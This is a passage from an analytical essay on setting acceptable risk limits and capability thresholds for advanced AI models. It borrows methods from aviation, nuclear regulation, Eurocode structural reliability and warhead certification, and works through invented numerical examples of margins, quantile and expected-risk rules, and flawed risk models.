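where C sets the overall strictness and a sets how fast the permitted frequency falls. If a is 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. If a is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Take a limit of 1 in a million per year for events that kill at least 1,000 people. For events that kill at least a million, it becomes 1 in a billion per year with a at 1, and 1 in a trillion with a at 2.

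Choosing a is a moral judgment. When a is 1, the limit allows disasters that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people to cause as many deaths per year, on average, as those that kill 10,000 to 100,000. People who prefer a higher value think a death matters more when many others die with it, perhaps because a large enough disaster destroys the hospitals and governments that survivors depend on. The main objection to a higher value is that money spent on preventing very large disasters could have saved more people from smaller ones.

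Regulators set these curves at very different levels. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency for an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The higher figure is British and covers the transport of dangerous substances, while the lower is Swiss and covers fixed installations and tunnels. Regulators agree more on individual risk, where many use a limit of 1 in a million per year. A developer who says that its limit for mass-casualty events matches "what other industries accept" could therefore have chosen any figure within a 100,000-fold range.

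Extrapolating to human extinction makes the problem worse. A 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction meets the common individual limit, because each person's chance of dying from it is 1 in a million, yet it averages 8,000 deaths per year. Extending the British figure to eight billion deaths, with a set to 1, gives a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion per year. Nobody could produce evidence for a figure that small. This is a reason to treat extinction separately, but it does not settle what the limit should be.

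### Limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that if regulators expect nuclear plant operators to show that a meltdown is very unlikely, they should expect much stronger evidence from companies whose products might cause human extinction. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposed in 2025 that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that the race to build very powerful AI ends with people losing control of it. He named it after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The Compton constant is an estimate of risk, R in the formal rule, so someone would still have to choose the acceptable level, r*, to compare it with.

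*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), from another group at Berkeley, recommends thresholds for "intolerable" risks in eight categories, which range from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks to deception, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. It describes such a threshold as a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible. It calls for adequate margins of safety and for governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. Much of this would improve current practice, but the thresholds should depend on how probable the scenarios are, rather than just whether they are possible. Koessler and colleagues point out that thresholds based only on possibility can be too restrictive, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. AI systems also already discriminate,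 so a useful limit on discrimination would have to be a rate.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see no need for a separate acceptable risk level for AI in military and other safety-critical systems. They argue that an AI component should meet the limits that already apply to the system around it, and that matching average human performance is not good enough. This is sensible for a model with one specified job, such as one built into an aircraft. It gives less guidance on a general-purpose model that a criminal might use against a hospital, where no existing limit applies.

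### Dividing a limit among models

A limit for society does not tell a developer how much risk one model may carry. As an invented example, let a government accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that AI models cause some named catastrophe, and let 10 developers have five deployed models each. Equal shares leave each model

$$\frac{10^{-4}}{10 \times 5} = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

or 2 in a million per year. This is the Concorde method with models in place of failure conditions.

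Equal shares guarantee that the total risk does not exceed 1 in 10,000, as long as every catastrophe counts against at least one model and every model stays within its share. This is because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, however closely the events are related.

When the models' risks overlap, equal shares are stricter than necessary. If all 50 models have the same flaw and would fail in the same event, the total probability is the same as one model's share, 2 in a million. The government could then let each model carry a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 without breaking its limit. It might still want a lower risk per model, because 50 models that fail together could do far more damage than one, and a frequency-severity curve would require a lower frequency for that damage.

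Models that can replace one another are harder to regulate. Suppose a criminal group could use any of the 50 models to plan an attack, and that using one raises its chance of success from almost zero to 1 in 1,000 per year. If one developer withdraws its model, the group uses another, so every developer can truthfully report that its own model adds no risk. Yet the total risk is ten times the government's limit. The regulator therefore has to estimate the risk if every developer offered the capability, and apply the limit to that.

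Attackers may also combine models, using one to find security holes and another to write convincing emails to a company's staff. Each model could look harmless when assessed alone. The guarantee then fails because no model's assessment includes the combined attack.

Dividing the risk budget by model rewards a company for splitting its product into many models. If every developer doubled its number of models, each model's share would fall to 1 in a million, even though no existing model had become more dangerous. Dividing the budget by developer avoids this incentive. A regulator could reserve some of the budget for newcomers, or give smaller shares to models that only a few vetted customers can use.

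Regulators can also divide a limit among causes. The US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later adopted one combined limit of 100 in a million, which Koessler and colleagues note is about the same total. A combined limit lets a company focus its safety effort where it reduces risk most, but someone has to add up the risks correctly.

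### The risk AI adds and the total risk

For harms that would occur without AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk, the risk that the model adds. Suppose the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is already 5% a year. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on total risk would forbid every model, including one that made attacks rarer. The choice between limiting total and marginal risk hardly matters for loss of control over an AI system, because that risk is zero without AI.

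The limit should state the added risk in absolute terms, because a relative increase can mislead. In the paper's example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The strongest objection to marginal limits is that small increases add up when the baseline moves. Under a relative limit they compound, so 25 releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together raise it more than tenfold. The problem gets worse if a developer's baseline includes models that it only expects competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

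Fixing the baseline at a date stops it from drifting but makes the risk estimates less accurate. After ten years, assessors would have to estimate how many cyberattacks there would have been if neither attackers nor defenders had gained the newer AI tools. A regulator could limit both the risk each model adds to the fixed baseline and the total risk all models have added since the baseline date. The limit on each model gives its developer a specific number to stay under, and the combined limit covers models that each seem to add nothing because another model could replace them. Only a public body is likely to enforce the combined limit, because no single company controls the total.

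### Benefits, delay and harm that nobody can undo

Benefits affect how high the risk limit should be. Maritime regulators have tried to calculate such a limit. They used aviation to estimate how much benefit to society should outweigh the risk of one death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method suits AI, because revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

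Delaying the release of an AI model that would save lives means some people die whom it could have saved. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 people a year, and its release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills a million. The expected death toll from the accident is 100. Delaying release by six months for more safety work would lose 1,000 lives, so the delay looks wrong even if the work removed the danger completely. But if the chance of the accident is 1 in 100, the expected death toll is 10,000 and the delay is clearly right. Assessors can easily disagree by a factor of 100 about risks of this kind, so the lives lost to delay matter but often can't settle the decision. Fewer lives would be lost if vetted medical researchers could use the model in the meantime.

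The comparison changes when the harm is irreversible. Regulators and engineers can learn from most disasters, and the FAA's confidence in its numbers comes largely from service experience. Nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, and people who had permanently lost control of an AI system might be unable to use what they learned. Extinction would also end the benefits that a delay usually only postpones, and it would prevent all future human lives. Anyone who gives those lives any weight has a strong reason to set a much lower risk limit for irreversible harm than for a recoverable disaster of the same immediate size.

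It is harder to say how low the limit should be. HSE says there is no such thing as "nil risk", and a limit of exactly zero would forbid almost any activity. If the limit is 1 in a billion per year and assessors cannot tell whether the true risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, no capable model can pass with a small α, so the limit works as a ban until somebody finds better evidence. Supporters of near-zero limits may be happy with that outcome, but they should say so openly, because a government that adopted the limit without realising it was a ban might quietly accept weak evidence instead.

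The FAA's rule on single failures is a more practical model. An AI regulator could require that no single failure lead to irreversible harm, whether the failure is in a safeguard, a test or a person's judgement. Developers could design systems to meet this rule, and outsiders could look for violations. The rule would not guarantee a low probability of irreversible harm, because several safeguards may have the same weakness, so it should be used in addition to a numerical limit.

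### Who may set the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and he saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts also decide what society must accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people per year, comparable to the risks of routine living. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies instead appeal to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks, and that this weakens safety standards for military AI.

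A company that profits from releasing a model has a conflict of interest, so it should not have the last word on how much danger the release may bring to other people. Newman and colleagues make the same point using the example of food and medicines, where the law does not let manufacturers be the sole judges of safety. The argument holds however seriously one takes existential risk, but if extinction is a real possibility, leaving the risk limit to a few companies is even worse.

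Their account of the history is less convincing. They credit American safety thresholds largely to broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, but the FAA's own explanation of its 1 in a billion figure describes regulators making rough estimates.

The British nuclear limits had more public involvement. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said the evaluation should be based on public opinion. HSE published its document in 1988 and invited comments. After a second inquiry examined it closely, HSE published a revised edition in 1992. When HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power, its consultation drew over 150 responses, according to its report *Reducing Risks, Protecting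 People*. In this process experts draft the limits, the public raises objections and an accountable body decides. It is only modestly democratic, but governments could repeat it for AI.

Experts told HSE in the 1980s that ordinary people cannot judge a 1 in a million risk, but HSE took the view that the people who bear a risk are entitled to the best technical advice and a part in the decision. Speed is a more serious difficulty, because six years passed between Layfield's recommendation and the revised document, and AI developers release new models every few months. A regulator could set a provisional limit quickly and revise it after public consultation. Risks that cross borders are harder to deal with, because an AI-assisted attack can kill people in countries that had no say in the limit. National regulators could coordinate, but nobody yet has an obvious right to accept a risk of extinction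 on behalf of everyone.

The same reasoning applies to α, the permitted chance of being wrong about the limit. Raising α shifts some of the burden of mistakes from the developer and people who would have benefited from the model to potential victims. Whoever has the right to choose r* should therefore choose α as well, even though a company might reasonably see it as a technical setting and leave it to its statisticians.

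## Calculating the threshold and its margin

Given a risk limit r* and a permitted exceedance probability α, one can calculate the capability threshold from an estimate of how risk rises with capability. Structural engineers have done this kind of calculation for decades, because they have to decide how thick to make a beam without knowing exactly how strong it will be or how much snow will land on the roof. The same arithmetic applies easily to AI, but most of the data that engineers use do not exist for AI.

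### How engineers size a margin

An engineer starts with a limit-state function, a quantity that falls to zero or below when the structure fails. In the simplest case it is

$$g = \text{resistance} - \text{load}$$

Both terms are uncertain, so g is too. If g has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$, the probability of failure is

$$P_f = \Phi(-\beta), \qquad \beta = \frac{\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

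where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Engineers call β the reliability index. It is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure.

In an invented example, a beam can carry 500 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 40. Its heaviest load in 50 years averages 310, with a standard deviation of 30. The average gap between strength and load is therefore 190. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2} = 50$, so β is 190/50 = 3.8 and the chance of failure in 50 years is about 7 in 100,000.

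This beam just meets the European target for an ordinary building. BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of the standard that sets out the basis of structural design in Europe, recommends these minimum values:

| Consequences of failure | Examples | β over 50 years | Failure probability, Φ(−β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, storage barns | 3.3 | About 5 in 10,000 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | About 7 in 100,000 |
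| High | Concert halls, grandstands | 4.3 | About 9 in a million |

CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), a draft of the second generation of the standard, keeps all three figures. Its one-year target reliability index for homes and offices is 4.7, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million.

Engineers use failure probabilities such as 7 in 100,000 to compare designs and adjust building codes. The figures are not forecasts of how many buildings will fall down. BSI calls them "notional" and warns that the real failure rate depends heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out.

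Targets also differ between expert bodies. *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), suggests a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per year for the most common design situation, roughly ten times what the Eurocode allows. Its targets also vary with the cost of safety. Where failure would have large consequences, it suggests 1 in a million per year if extra safety is cheap and 1 in 10,000 if it is expensive.

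### Partial safety factors

Few engineers calculate β for a house. Most use partial safety factors, which are fixed numbers that make each input more pessimistic. Under the Eurocode, an engineer typically multiplies the permanent load by 1.35 and the load from wind, snow or occupants by 1.5, then divides the strength of the concrete by 1.5. The strength used is usually a "characteristic" value, which 95% of samples would exceed. The design passes if the reduced strength is at least as great as the increased load, which the engineer can check without calculating a probability.

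In principle, these factors come from β. The standard splits the requirement on the gap into separate requirements on the load and the resistance. The engineer assumes a load with only a Φ(−0.7β) chance of being exceeded, and a resistance with only a Φ(−0.8β) chance that the true value is lower. When β is 3.8, those chances are about 0.4% and 0.1%. Each partial factor is the ratio between one of these pessimistic values and the corresponding characteristic value.

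The invented beam fails this simple check, even though its true β is exactly on target. Its pessimistic load is 310 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 30, or about 390, which exceeds its pessimistic resistance of 500 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 40, or about 378. The weights of 0.7 and 0.8 work tolerably for a wide range of structures but are slightly too cautious for this one.

The errors can be much larger, and in either direction. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculates β for 810 typical design cases that use the standard factors. With the most cautious of three permitted formulas, the average was 3.74, close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, even though all of them pass the same check. These values correspond to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000 over 50 years. Using separate factors for wind, snow and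 occupants (1.94, 2.35 and 1.60) and a lower factor for permanent load nearly halved the spread.

According to BSI, the leading principle in setting the Eurocode's factors was calibration to a long tradition of building. Engineers knew roughly which designs stayed up, and chose most of the factors to reproduce those designs rather than deriving them from probability theory.

### Chance constraints and nuclear warheads

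Planners in other fields know the same idea as a chance constraint, a requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability. A hospital might want enough blood in its store on at least 95% of days. If daily demand is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$P(\text{demand} > \text{stock}) \le 5\% \quad\text{means}\quad \mu + 1.645\,\sigma \le \text{stock}$$

A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time; this multiplier is usually written z. The constraint thus becomes the best estimate plus a margin. The formal rule for c* is a chance constraint on risk, with r* in place of the stock.

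American nuclear weapons designers have a harder version of the problem, because they haven't been able to test the finished product since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the weapons laboratories began developing a way to judge the stockpile without these tests in 2001, which they call quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

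A warhead's first stage must release a certain minimum energy to set off the second. The margin M is the best estimate of the energy the first stage will release minus the best estimate of that minimum. The uncertainty U is the amount by which the energy released could fall short of its estimate plus the amount by which the true minimum could exceed its estimate. If M/U is above 1, the warhead should work even if both estimates are as wrong as the designers think credible.

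The US National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* judged the approach sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories had not agreed on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. If both estimates have independent normal errors of the same size, a ratio of exactly 1 means an 8% chance of failure when U is one standard deviation and a 0.2% chance when it is two. The council also noted that errors may have no firm upper bound, and that U is itself an estimate. An AI developer who announces a "safety margin" without defining it leaves readers with the same ambiguity.

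### From a risk model to a capability threshold

Applying this arithmetic to AI requires a risk model, a calculation that links capability to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one for cyberattacks. It divides the risk into four parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts estimate each part for attackers without AI, and then for attackers using an AI model with a given benchmark score, giving a most likely value and a range each time. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and combines them to produce a distribution for the total risk.

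A simple formula can summarise such a distribution at each capability level:

$$\ln R(c) = \ln R_0 + b\,(c - 100) + \varepsilon$$

Here c is the model's score on some capability index, R₀ is the best estimate of the yearly risk at a score of 100, and b measures how steeply risk rises with capability. The last term, ε, is the assessors' error, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The formula uses logarithms because estimates of rare events tend to be off by a factor of three or ten rather than by a fixed amount.

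The limit-state function is now $\ln r^* - \ln R(c)$, which falls below zero when the risk is over the limit. The rule that the chance of this must be no more than α becomes

$$\ln R_0 + b\,(c - 100) + z\sigma \le \ln r^*$$

and solving for the highest c that satisfies it gives

$$c^* = 100 + \frac{\ln(r^*/R_0) - z\sigma}{b}$$

The size of the margin in index points is $z\sigma/b$.

An invented example shows how large that can be. Assessors think that a model with an index of 100 carries a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a named catastrophe, and that this risk doubles with every 5 points. That makes b equal to ln 2 / 5, or 0.1386. The government's limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the risk at index 100. If the best estimate were exactly right, the threshold would be

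$$100 + \frac{\ln 100}{0.1386} = 100 + \frac{4.605}{0.1386} = 133.2$$

The assessors are not that sure. They put σ at 2.303, which is ln 10. This means they see about a two-in-three chance that the true risk is within a factor of ten of their estimate, in either direction. With α at 5%, z is 1.645 and the threshold becomes

$$100 + \frac{4.605 - 1.645 \times 2.303}{0.1386} = 100 + \frac{0.817}{0.1386} = 105.9$$

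At the best-estimate threshold of 133.2, the risk is as likely to be above the limit as below it. Allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold to 105.9, which removes 27 of the 33 points between index 100 and the best-estimate threshold. The best estimate of the risk at 105.9 is only about 2 in a million per year, a factor of 44 below the limit, and a developer might find that absurdly cautious.

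A threshold needs confidence that the risk is low enough. Murray and colleagues illustrate a claim that is useful but different, that above a certain score one can be 90% confident that expected damage exceeds a stated sum. In the example, assessors are 95% sure that the risk is under the limit at 105.9, but they don't become 90% sure that it is over the limit until 154.5. For the almost 50 points in between, the evidence supports neither statement. A regulator who waited to be 90% sure that the risk was over the limit would set the threshold at 154.5.

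### A simple code for AI

A regulator could turn this example into a partial factor by requiring that 44 times the best estimate of a model's risk stay under the limit. Assessors who estimate several inputs separately need a factor for each, which is easy to get wrong.

Suppose the total risk is the product of four inputs (attackers, attempts, the chance of success, and the chance that a successful attack is severe enough to count). If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.151, or a factor of about 3.2, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4} \times 1.151 = 2.303$, as in the example. A cautious assessor might set each input at the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, which is 6.6 times the best estimate. The product of the four factors is then about 2,000 instead of 44, and the threshold drops to 78.6. The assessor believes that α is 5%, but has in effect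 chosen 0.05%, because all four inputs are very unlikely to be that bad at once. Multiplying each best estimate by only 2.6 would give the intended 5%.

This calculation assumes that the errors in the four inputs are independent. If the same experts were too optimistic about all four, for instance because they underestimated criminals in general, the errors would all be in the same direction and the threshold of 78.6 would be about right for α at 5%. Assessors should therefore state whether they think their errors are related, since this can matter as much as the size of the errors.

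A fixed code would also have the weakness that Köhler and colleagues found in the Eurocode. A factor of 44 suits a harm that assessors can estimate to within a factor of ten, but it would be far too lenient if they could estimate the harm only to within a factor of 100.

### Limiting the average risk instead

The calculation so far uses a quantile rule, which limits the chance that the risk exceeds r*. An expected-risk rule instead keeps the average risk below r*.

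When assessors may be wrong by large factors, the average is much higher than the best estimate. A risk ten times higher than expected adds far more to the average than a risk ten times lower takes away. With normal errors in the logarithm, the average is the best estimate multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which in the example is about 14. The threshold is then

$$100 + \frac{\ln(r^*/R_0) - \sigma^2/2}{b} = 100 + \frac{4.605 - 2.651}{0.1386} = 114.1$$

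This threshold, 114.1, is about 8 points more permissive than the quantile rule's 105.9. A model at 114.1 has a 12.5% chance of exceeding the risk limit, while a model at 105.9 has an average risk of about a third of the limit.

The expected-risk rule becomes stricter than the quantile rule when σ is large enough, because its margin grows with σ squared, while the quantile rule's margin grows in proportion to σ. With α at 5%, the two thresholds coincide when σ is 3.29, a factor of about 27.

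| σ | As a factor | Quantile rule, α = 5% | Expected-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.576 | 1.8 | 126.4 | 132.0 |
| 1.151 | 3.2 | 119.6 | 128.4 |
| 2.303 | 10 | 105.9 | 114.1 |
| 4.605 | 100 | 78.6 | 56.7 |

The expected-risk rule suits one-time decisions, because the average risk for a single decision is the probability of catastrophe, given everything the assessors know. It also needs no α. Similarly, under the draft from CEN, structural engineers can include natural variation, limited data and errors in the calculation method in one failure probability, so the Eurocode target is closer to a limit on average risk than to a limit on a quantile.

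The quantile rule can also accept two risks separately but reject them together. Suppose two unrelated harms each have a 4% chance of being far over their limit and are otherwise negligible. With α at 5%, each passes on its own. But the chance that at least one is far over is almost 8%, so a regulator who assessed them jointly would reject the pair.

The quantile rule has the advantage of depending less on guesses about extreme values. An expected-risk rule can depend mainly on these values, which are the part of the distribution that the assessors thought about least. In the last row of the table, more than 60% of the average risk comes from values of R above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Capping R at 1 raises the expected-risk threshold from 56.7 to about 64 but doesn't change the quantile threshold.

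The rules also differ in how they handle errors shared by many decisions. The National Research Council compares a stockpile in which 10% of the warheads are duds with one that has a 10% chance of being all duds. The average failure rate is the same, but using two warheads raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first stockpile and leaves it at 90% in the second. A regulator who uses one risk model to approve 50 AI models is in the second situation, because if the risk model underestimates the risk, it probably does so for all 50. An expected-risk rule treats the two situations alike, while a quantile rule with α at 5% rejects the second unless the limit is high enough to allow the bad case.

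Requiring a model to pass both rules seems best. This is no stricter than the quantile rule alone when σ is modest. When σ is very large, it guards against approving a model that passes the quantile rule at a small α but still has an enormous tail risk.

### What better evidence is worth

Halving σ in the example, from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3.2, raises the quantile threshold from 105.9 to 119.6. If new models gained 10 points a year, a developer could release models about 16 months more advanced without anyone accepting more risk. This higher threshold gives developers a commercial reason to pay for research on attackers and defences, which a threshold without an explicit margin does not.

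But halving σ is hard. With the four equally uncertain inputs described above, learning the exact value of one reduces σ only from 2.303 to 1.994 and raises the threshold by less than 4 points. To halve σ, assessors would have to learn the exact values of three of the four, or halve the uncertainty of every one. When the inputs are unequally uncertain, the most uncertain one is usually the best to study, since it contributes most to the total uncertainty.

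The 13.7-point gain assumes that the best estimate stays the same, but a study informative enough to halve σ will normally move the estimate too. If the assessors' original uncertainty was well calibrated, the new threshold will average 119.6, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. That leaves about a 17% chance that the study will lower the threshold. The calculation is invalid if the developer publishes only favorable results.

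Similarly, the Eurocode lets engineers assume that a material is stronger when they have more evidence. BSI gives tables for the strength they may assume after testing samples. Suppose the samples have an average strength of 100 and a scatter of 10%, and the engineer has no earlier knowledge of the scatter. With 30 tests the engineer may design for a strength of 66, with 10 tests for 55, and with 5 tests for 21. With 4 tests the formula gives a negative number, so the material is unusable. An engineer who already knows the scatter from similar materials may assume 66 after 5 tests. Background knowledge can therefore replace a lot of testing, as long as the new material is similar.

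Raising α is an easier way to raise the threshold than reducing σ, because it requires no new evidence about the risk. Moving α from 5% to 20% gives a threshold of 119.2, almost the same as halving σ. This is one more reason for whoever sets the risk limit to set α too, and to do it before the developer has a model waiting for release.

### Where the comparison with buildings fails

Engineers can measure most of what goes into β. Weather stations record wind and snow every year, and laboratories crush large numbers of concrete samples. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of data on harm from AI makes it hard to check a risk model against events. BSI says that ordinary statistics cannot interpret the results of one or very few tests without extensive prior information. No AI catastrophe has been observed, and σ in the example is the assessors' own judgement of how uncertain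 they are. If they are overconfident, the margin will be too small, and the formula provides no way to detect the error.

Like aircraft, buildings have a track record that can make up for weak theory. Köhler and colleagues found that two of the three permitted formulas give average β values of 3.51 and 3.48, well below the official target. They are not alarmed, because countries have used the Eurocodes for about 20 years without reported evidence of more failures. CEN lets authorities take their reliability target from existing structures whose safety they consider satisfactory. Nobody can calibrate an AI factor of 44 this way. A few years without a catastrophe would be good evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 2, but would give almost no evidence about whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

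A margin covers errors in the estimates but not blunders, such as an attack route that nobody included in the risk model. The Eurocode deals with blunders separately. For buildings like concert halls, it allows engineers to increase the loads by a further 10%, but BSI normally prefers other measures, such as having an outside organisation check the design and inspect the construction. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probability estimates with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI needs both, but that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees because developers train them instead of designing their parts.

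The last difficulty is how to measure capability, the horizontal axis. Engineers all measure load in the same units, but AI capability has no single agreed scale, and the index in the example is fictional. Rescaling an index, for example by replacing every score with its square root, would change the formula but not which models pass. The choice of index matters when two indices rank models differently. A model might score 100 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities and 125 on a test of carrying out a whole attack, so whether it passes a threshold of 105.9 would depend on which test the developer chose. Murray and colleagues note that benchmarks are imperfect proxies and that one score may reflect several abilities.

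A developer can reduce this problem by using a separate index for each harm, built from tasks that the risk model identifies as obstacles for attackers. These tasks will also become too easy for new models. Before retiring a test, the developer should run several models on both the old test and its replacement, so that it can convert c* to the new scale without making the threshold more lenient.

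## When the risk model itself may be wrong

The 27-point margin in the index example covers errors in the numbers that assessors put into the formula. It depends on the formula being right, with risk doubling every 5 points and the assessors' errors following a bell curve. Touzet and colleagues call errors in the numbers estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. They call the mismatch between a simplified model and the world approximation error, which can persist however much data there is.

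They give the example of a risk model that treats each phishing attempt (a message meant to trick someone into revealing a password, say) as an independent event, although real attackers learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, and the first has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If every attempt has that same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If each attempt is instead 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, the probability is about 23%. An assessor who assumed a constant chance would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 23, even with no error in the estimate of the first attempt's chance.

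### When the argument is flawed

Any calculated risk depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this dependence as

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

A safety report usually gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is 1 in a million per year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the yearly probability is 1%. The possible flaw then contributes 10 in a million, ten times the calculated risk. The total is about 11 in a million, and halving the calculated risk would reduce that total by less than 5%.

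A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and calculation errors. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An AI risk model could fail in any of these ways. Attackers may not behave like today's criminals, the assessors may have missed an attack route, or someone may have made a mistake in a spreadsheet.

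Particle physics has a close precedent for a tiny calculated risk. An analysis for the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is, since nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their repaired argument gave an even lower risk, but nobody could have known that before the repair.

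According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes, spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. That figure may be fair if the physics is right, but it can't be anyone's overall probability, because people make mistakes far more often than that.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but if the calculated risk is 1 in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. If the calculated risk were 10%, an extra 1 in 100,000 from possible flaws would make almost no difference. Possible flaws therefore matter most where the risk limit is strictest.

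In the index example, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. Under the expected-risk rule, if harm is 1% likely when the risk model is flawed, the chance of a flaw must be below 1 in 100 for any capability level to pass, however small the calculated risk. (A less capable AI model would presumably be less dangerous even if the risk model were flawed, but someone would have to show that.) Under the quantile rule, suppose assessors see a 3% chance that the risk model is so wrong that the risk exceeds the limit at every capability level under consideration. That uses up three of the five percentage points in α, and the threshold drops from 105.9 to 99.3. If the chance is 5%, none of those levels passes.

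The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The black hole analysis took this approach, combining three arguments: that such black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that any stable, neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer could likewise argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability and, separately, that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. These arguments are independent only if they rest on different evidence. If the same team used the same weak attacks to test both the ability and the safeguards, one mistake could undermine both arguments.

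### Six levels of analysis

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treatment, which differ in how much of this uncertainty the analyst tries to express. The table follows the summary by Touzet and colleagues and adds a last column on what each level allows someone to do when setting a threshold.

| Level | What the analyst works out | Threshold it can support |
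|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists | A warning or a ban |
| 1 | The worst possible damage | A cap on severity, whatever the probability |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound on damage | A less extreme cap |
| 3 | A single best estimate of the risk | A threshold with α at about 50% |
| 4 | One curve of probability against damage, with all uncertainty merged | An expected-risk rule |
| 5 | A family of such curves, showing how far the evidence or the experts disagree | A quantile rule with a chosen α |

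The formal rule for c* needs Level 5, because α concerns how much belief falls on curves that exceed the limit. A Level 4 analysis has already mixed chance variation with lack of knowledge, so α can't be recovered from it.

Higher-level analyses express more about uncertainty, but they aren't necessarily more cautious, and a worst-case analysis at Level 1 is often the most restrictive. A full analysis is also complex and costly, and Paté-Cornell asks when it is worth doing. A sensible answer for AI is to stop at the first level that gives enough information to make the decision. If a model would be acceptable even on a pessimistic bound, there is no need to spend months asking experts for probability distributions.

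### Averaging over risk models

Experts who cannot agree on one risk model can use several. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus in frontier AI, so such disagreement will probably be normal.

Suppose a second team studies the index example and puts the risk at index 100 at 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the first team's estimate. The two teams agree about everything else. Used alone, the second team's risk model gives a threshold of 72.7, compared with 105.9 for the first team's.

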